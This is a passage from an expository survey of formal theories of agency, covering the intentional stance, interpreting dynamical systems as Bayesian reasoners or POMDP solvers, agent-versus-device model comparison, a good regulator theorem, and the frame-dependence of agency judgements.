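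This stricter standard also excludes some goals of living things. Pacific salmon swim up rivers to breed and die soon afterwards. The goal of reaching the breeding grounds predicts their behaviour very well, but it doesn't help the individual salmon stay alive. Biehl's working definition allows for such goals. A defender of the autopoietic account could reply that the norm belongs to the salmon's lineage, which does continue. The goal would then belong to the lineage rather than the individual fish, and we could ascribe it only if our entity set included lineages.

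## Is agency in the system or in the description of it?

Whether a pattern has a positive ι doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful, but some researchers think agency does. We can describe almost anything as wanting something, so they ask when such a description fits. They start from Dennett, whose view of prediction is also the basis for MacDermott and colleagues' score.

We take what Dennett calls the physical stance when we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and predict what it will do from its beliefs and desires. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is about equally easy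 to describe either way. For the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers that makes up the network.

*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) calls the attempt to express this idea mathematically "as-if" agency. Researchers in this programme leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

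### When a state can count as a belief

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) starts with a machine that has a set of internal states, a set of possible inputs, and fixed probabilities of moving between states on each input. An interpretation adds a model of a hidden outside world and the inputs it produces, and an *interpretation map* that assigns a belief to each state of the machine, meaning a probability for each possible state of the hidden world. Both the model and the map exist only in the description.

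The beliefs must change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the hidden state $h$ never changes, and let $\phi(s\mid h)$ be the probability of input $s$ according to the model. If the machine can go from state $m$ to state $m'$ on input $s$, the beliefs $b_m$ and $b_{m'}$ must satisfy

$$b_{m'}(h)=\frac{b_m(h)\,\phi(s\mid h)}{\sum_{h'}b_m(h')\,\phi(s\mid h')}.$$

This is the *consistency condition*. A more general version allows the hidden state to change.

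One example in the paper is a counter that goes up by 1 on one input and down by 1 on the other. Suppose these inputs are heads and tails, respectively, from a coin that lands heads either 75% or 25% of the time. We can then interpret a count of $k$ as the belief that the coin has probability $3^k/(1+3^k)$ of being the one that favours heads. (The paper's formula gives probabilities that sum to one half, which must be a slip.) The last column of the table gives the beliefs if the two possible biases are 90% and 10%.

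| Count | Belief that the coin favours heads (75% or 25%) | Same belief (90% or 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25% | 10% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% |

We can check one step. At a count of 1, the middle column gives 75%. After another head, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.75\times 0.75}{0.75\times 0.75+0.25\times 0.25}=0.9,$$

which is the belief for a count of 2.

Both columns satisfy the condition, and nothing in the counter determines which one is right. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and add that a designer's intention or an evolutionary history might favour one interpretation, but these are facts about something outside the machine. If the inputs come from someone pressing two buttons alternately, rather than from a coin, the beliefs are wrong but still consistent. The definition is meant to allow this, because a system that reasons well in one environment may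 end up in another.

Still, an observer can't attribute just any beliefs to the counter. If it couldn't go above 2, neither column would fit. In the middle column, for example, another head should raise the belief from 90% to 96%, but the count would stay at 2.

Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which the belief is the same in every state, and some machines have only trivial interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that, for machines with finitely many states, whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. If any state can follow any other on every input, however rarely, the machine has only trivial interpretations, so a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of jumping to each wrong state would have no meaningful beliefs. The exact condition is therefore too strict for most physical systems, but Virgo and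 colleagues expect that a similar condition can be found for approximate reasoning.

The condition also puts no constraint on what happens after an input that the belief rules out. For example, another of their machines has three states, which we can read as "unsure", "certain of A" and "certain of B". If the machine is in the "certain of A" state and the input indicates B, it may move to any of the three states, and the interpretation still counts as consistent.

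### Adding goals and actions

The counter only receives inputs, so we can interpret it as reasoning but not as acting. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add outputs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which actions earn rewards and can affect a hidden state that the decision-maker observes only in part. Biehl and Virgo say that we can interpret a machine as solving such a problem if its beliefs are consistent and its output in every state is the best action for the belief attached to that state:

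$$\omega(m)=\pi^*(b_m).$$

Here $\omega(m)$ is the machine's output in state $m$, and $\pi^*$ is the rule that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose our counter also displays a guess about the next toss: heads when the count is zero or more, tails when it is negative. If each correct guess earns a point, this is the best way to guess under both columns of the table. We can therefore interpret the counter as an agent that wants to guess correctly, although it never receives any points. The reward, like the hidden state, exists only in the interpretation. Biehl and Virgo therefore use "agent" for the machine together with the decision problem, so the machine alone is not an agent.

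Biehl and Virgo's own example comes from a problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability of one of two hidden states, and its output changes when that number crosses 0.1188. Biehl and Virgo list the payoffs as rewards, but the outputs are optimal only if we treat the payoffs as costs.

Unlike Dennett's approach, this one requires only that an interpretation be consistent with the machine's dynamics, not that it improve anyone's predictions. It also doesn't depend on how the machine was created, as the causal tests for goals do.

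### Everything is optimal for something

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) consider only a system's outward behaviour, which is the probabilities of its outputs after any series of inputs. They ask whether this behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal in some environment. The environment is again part of the interpretation and needn't resemble the real one. It produces a success signal that the system can't observe, and the goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at least once.

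Every system passes this test. If success is impossible whatever the system does, then all behaviour is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal.

We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the behaviour to be the *only* optimal one. McGregor and colleagues prove that exactly the deterministic systems meet this requirement. Random behaviour can't be uniquely optimal, because if it is optimal, so are the deterministic behaviours it mixes. For any deterministic behaviour, we can imagine an environment in which any deviation makes success impossible. A stone that always warms up in the sun therefore meets the requirement, since it behaves as if it believed that doing anything else would make it fail forever.

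So we can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for something. McGregor and colleagues see this as a kind of no-go theorem, though they doubt that anyone would find it useful to explain a real agent by such a belief. Their framework can't yet rank interpretations. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, which means judging a system only against others with the same limits, such as limited memory. They have only begun to study this.

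Even for a sensible goal, the same behaviour can fit quite different beliefs. Suppose a first attempt succeeds 90% of the time. Success leads to room X and failure leads to room Y, which looks the same. Button A brings success in X, and button B brings success in Y. Anyone who needs to succeed only once should press B, because in X they have already succeeded. We can describe a system that presses B either as certain that it is in Y or as believing that it is probably in X, where it has nothing left to gain. McGregor and colleagues show that there is a consistent interpretation of each sort.

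### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues do have a way to rank descriptions. They compare how well two kinds of description predict the same behaviour. A *device* description gives a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it, apart from some share of mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, then

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d},$$

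where $M_g$ is the average probability of the behaviour under all the agent descriptions, weighted by how plausible each was to begin with, and $M_d$ is the same average for devices.

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, where an experimenter moves a triangle one square at a time. A device description is a table that gives the next move for each combination of the last move and what is in the square ahead. There are 24 combinations, so there are about 280 trillion possible tables. In an agent description, the triangle takes a shortest route to one of the balloons. Orseau and colleagues report that device descriptions explain some paths better and agent descriptions explain others. The triangle can also switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as it rarely does so. Since a person chose the paths, the experiments can show whether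 the verdicts seem sensible but not whether the triangle really was an agent.

If a triangle moves ten squares in a straight line to one of four balloons, with the other three behind it, their formulas without goal changes give the path a probability of 1/44 under the agent descriptions and 1/286 under the device descriptions. The triangle is therefore an agent with probability 87%. A puck sliding across ice would get the same probability if a balloon happened to be in its way. If there were forty possible goals instead of four, with all the others behind the triangle, the probability for the same path would fall to 39%.

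The result is different for a triangle that keeps circling the room along its walls. Each step takes it one square closer to any given balloon or one square further away, so exactly half the steps in each complete circuit lead away. A device can produce this path with the simple rule of going straight until it reaches a wall and then turning.

This kind of comparison can also deal with contrived goals. If longer descriptions get less weight, the goal of doing exactly what one does has no advantage over a device description, because it takes about as long to describe as the behaviour itself. Orseau and colleagues consider a general version in which a description of $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$. But a program that plans how to reach a goal is also a device, so adding the planner to any agent description turns it into a device description that is longer by a fixed number of bits. The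 evidence for an agent could then never exceed a fixed limit, however long we watched.

Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This gives agent descriptions an unfair advantage, because the time spent on their planning is not penalised, and nearly everything may then be classified as an agent. To compensate, one could reduce the weight of a goal, for example from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$. The size of this adjustment is a choice, and it can affect whether a system counts as an agent. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective, as the word "relative" in their subtitle suggests.

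### Does a doorstop have a model?

In 1970, Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the original theorem establishes this only for some regulators. They prove a different version, in which an observer can interpret every good regulator as *having* a model.

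Let $x$ be the state of the agent and $y$ the state of its environment. An observer chooses a set $G$ of acceptable pairs $(x,y)$. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $R$ within $G$ that the two together never leave once they are in it. The belief in state $x$ is then the set of environment states that can accompany $x$:

$$\psi(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in R\,\}.$$

These beliefs specify what is possible but give no probabilities.

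A room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each step, a thermostat reads the new temperature. It switches the heater off at 21 degrees and on at 19, and otherwise leaves it alone. Starting from (on, 19), the thermostat and room cycle through four pairs, (on, 19), (on, 20), (off, 21) and (off, 20). If these four pairs are $R$, then "on" means "the room is at 19 or 20", and "off" means "the room is at 20 or 21".

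Suppose the heater is on and the next reading is 20. A careful reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 20, but the thermostat stays in the state that means "19 or 20". The definition allows this loss of information, provided that the new belief includes every remaining possibility. It always does, because if $(x,y)$ is in $R$, the next pair $(x',y')$ is too, and so $y'$ belongs to $\psi(x')$. Conversely, if the beliefs update correctly, the system never leaves $R$. These two arguments make up nearly all of the theorem's proof.

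A theorem that applies to every regulator must also apply to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief about the door attributed to it never changes, however complicated its surroundings are. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose state changes with every clue. They think the important factor is how intertwined the system is with its environment, but they don't propose a way to measure this.

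The theorem also gives no reason to call the thermostat the agent instead of the room. The definition treats them alike except for a choice of which moves first, so with small changes we could describe the room as regulating the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be the active source of the interaction, whereas for Virgo and colleagues the difference between the two sides comes from the observer.

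Virgo and colleagues list three choices an observer must make: which system to treat as the agent and where its boundary is, what it is trying to do, and how it does it. The last choice matters because a system can have several sets $R$ within the same $G$, each giving different beliefs. They also suggest ways to do without the observer. One could study every possible boundary, goal and set $R$ together, score the choices numerically, or follow the theory of autopoiesis and let $G$ contain the states in which the system still exists. The limits that Beer and colleagues derived for a glider are a step towards this last option, although a glider that survives may be no more interesting than the doorstop.

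### Does every criterion need a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), by Abel and colleagues, makes a more general argument. It treats four properties as essential to agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having goals, and adapting. It concludes that all four depend on a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that Abel and colleagues call arbitrary.

They argue that almost any agent has several plausible boundaries. On the source of action, they argue that in some cases one reasonable choice of causal variables implies that there is an agent and another implies that there is none. For example, whether Kenton and colleagues count a thermometer as an agent depends on whether the model includes the thermometer's blueprint.

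Measures of goal-directedness similarly depend on which goals we allow. Whether a system adapts can also depend on how we describe it. For example, the guessing counter changes its guess from heads to tails if enough tails arrive. It adapts if we regard the count as setting its current policy, but not if we regard its policy as the rule "guess heads when the count is zero or more", because that rule never changes.

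These examples support the claim that judgements of agency depend on earlier choices. It doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary or equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert speeds exactly between frames, and observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collided. A comparable theory of agency would specify how judgements change when we move a boundary or redefine a variable, and which judgements stay the same under every reasonable change. Work on interpretation maps provides a small part of this. Observers may prefer different interpretations of the counter, but they can all check whether a given interpretation is consistent.

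### Where the machine comes from

Interpretations start from a machine whose states, inputs and outputs are already known, so we still need a definition of entities. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge this and leave the problem of finding a candidate system to other work, including Beer's study of the glider and the 2016 paper on spatiotemporal patterns by Biehl and colleagues.

We could try to combine the two approaches by turning Beer's results into a machine. Its states would be the configurations of a glider, plus one for "destroyed". Its inputs would be the classes of surroundings, and its output would be its current configuration. Because the Game of Life is deterministic, the theorem of McGregor and colleagues implies that the glider's behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal. But the same would be true of a block. The definition of entities identifies both as things we can interpret,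 but we would still need a restriction on goals to decide whether either is an agent.

Supporters of the interpretive approach can reply that Biehl also needs a frame, because the values of ι depend on the probabilities of the starting states and on which variables we use to describe the system. For example, we could describe the chain of two cells that never change colour, with all starting states equally likely, by the colour of cell 1 and whether the two cells match. These two variables are also constant and independent of each other. "The cells match at all three times" then becomes an entity with an ι of 1 bit. "Cell 2 is white at all three times", which was an entity before, is no longer even a pattern, because it now means "cell 1 is white and the cells match, or cell 1 is black and they don't", and patterns can't contain "or".

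This objection is correct, but the choice is more constrained with ι than with an interpretation. With ι, we choose the variables and probabilities once for the whole system, before we know which patterns will pass, then apply the same test everywhere, whereas we choose an interpretation separately for each candidate and can make it fit. The rules of a system can also favour some variables over others. In the Game of Life, most ways of mixing the cells into new variables would complicate the rule, which is a good reason to use the cells. The choice is less clear for a simulated biosphere, where particles and fields would both be reasonable.
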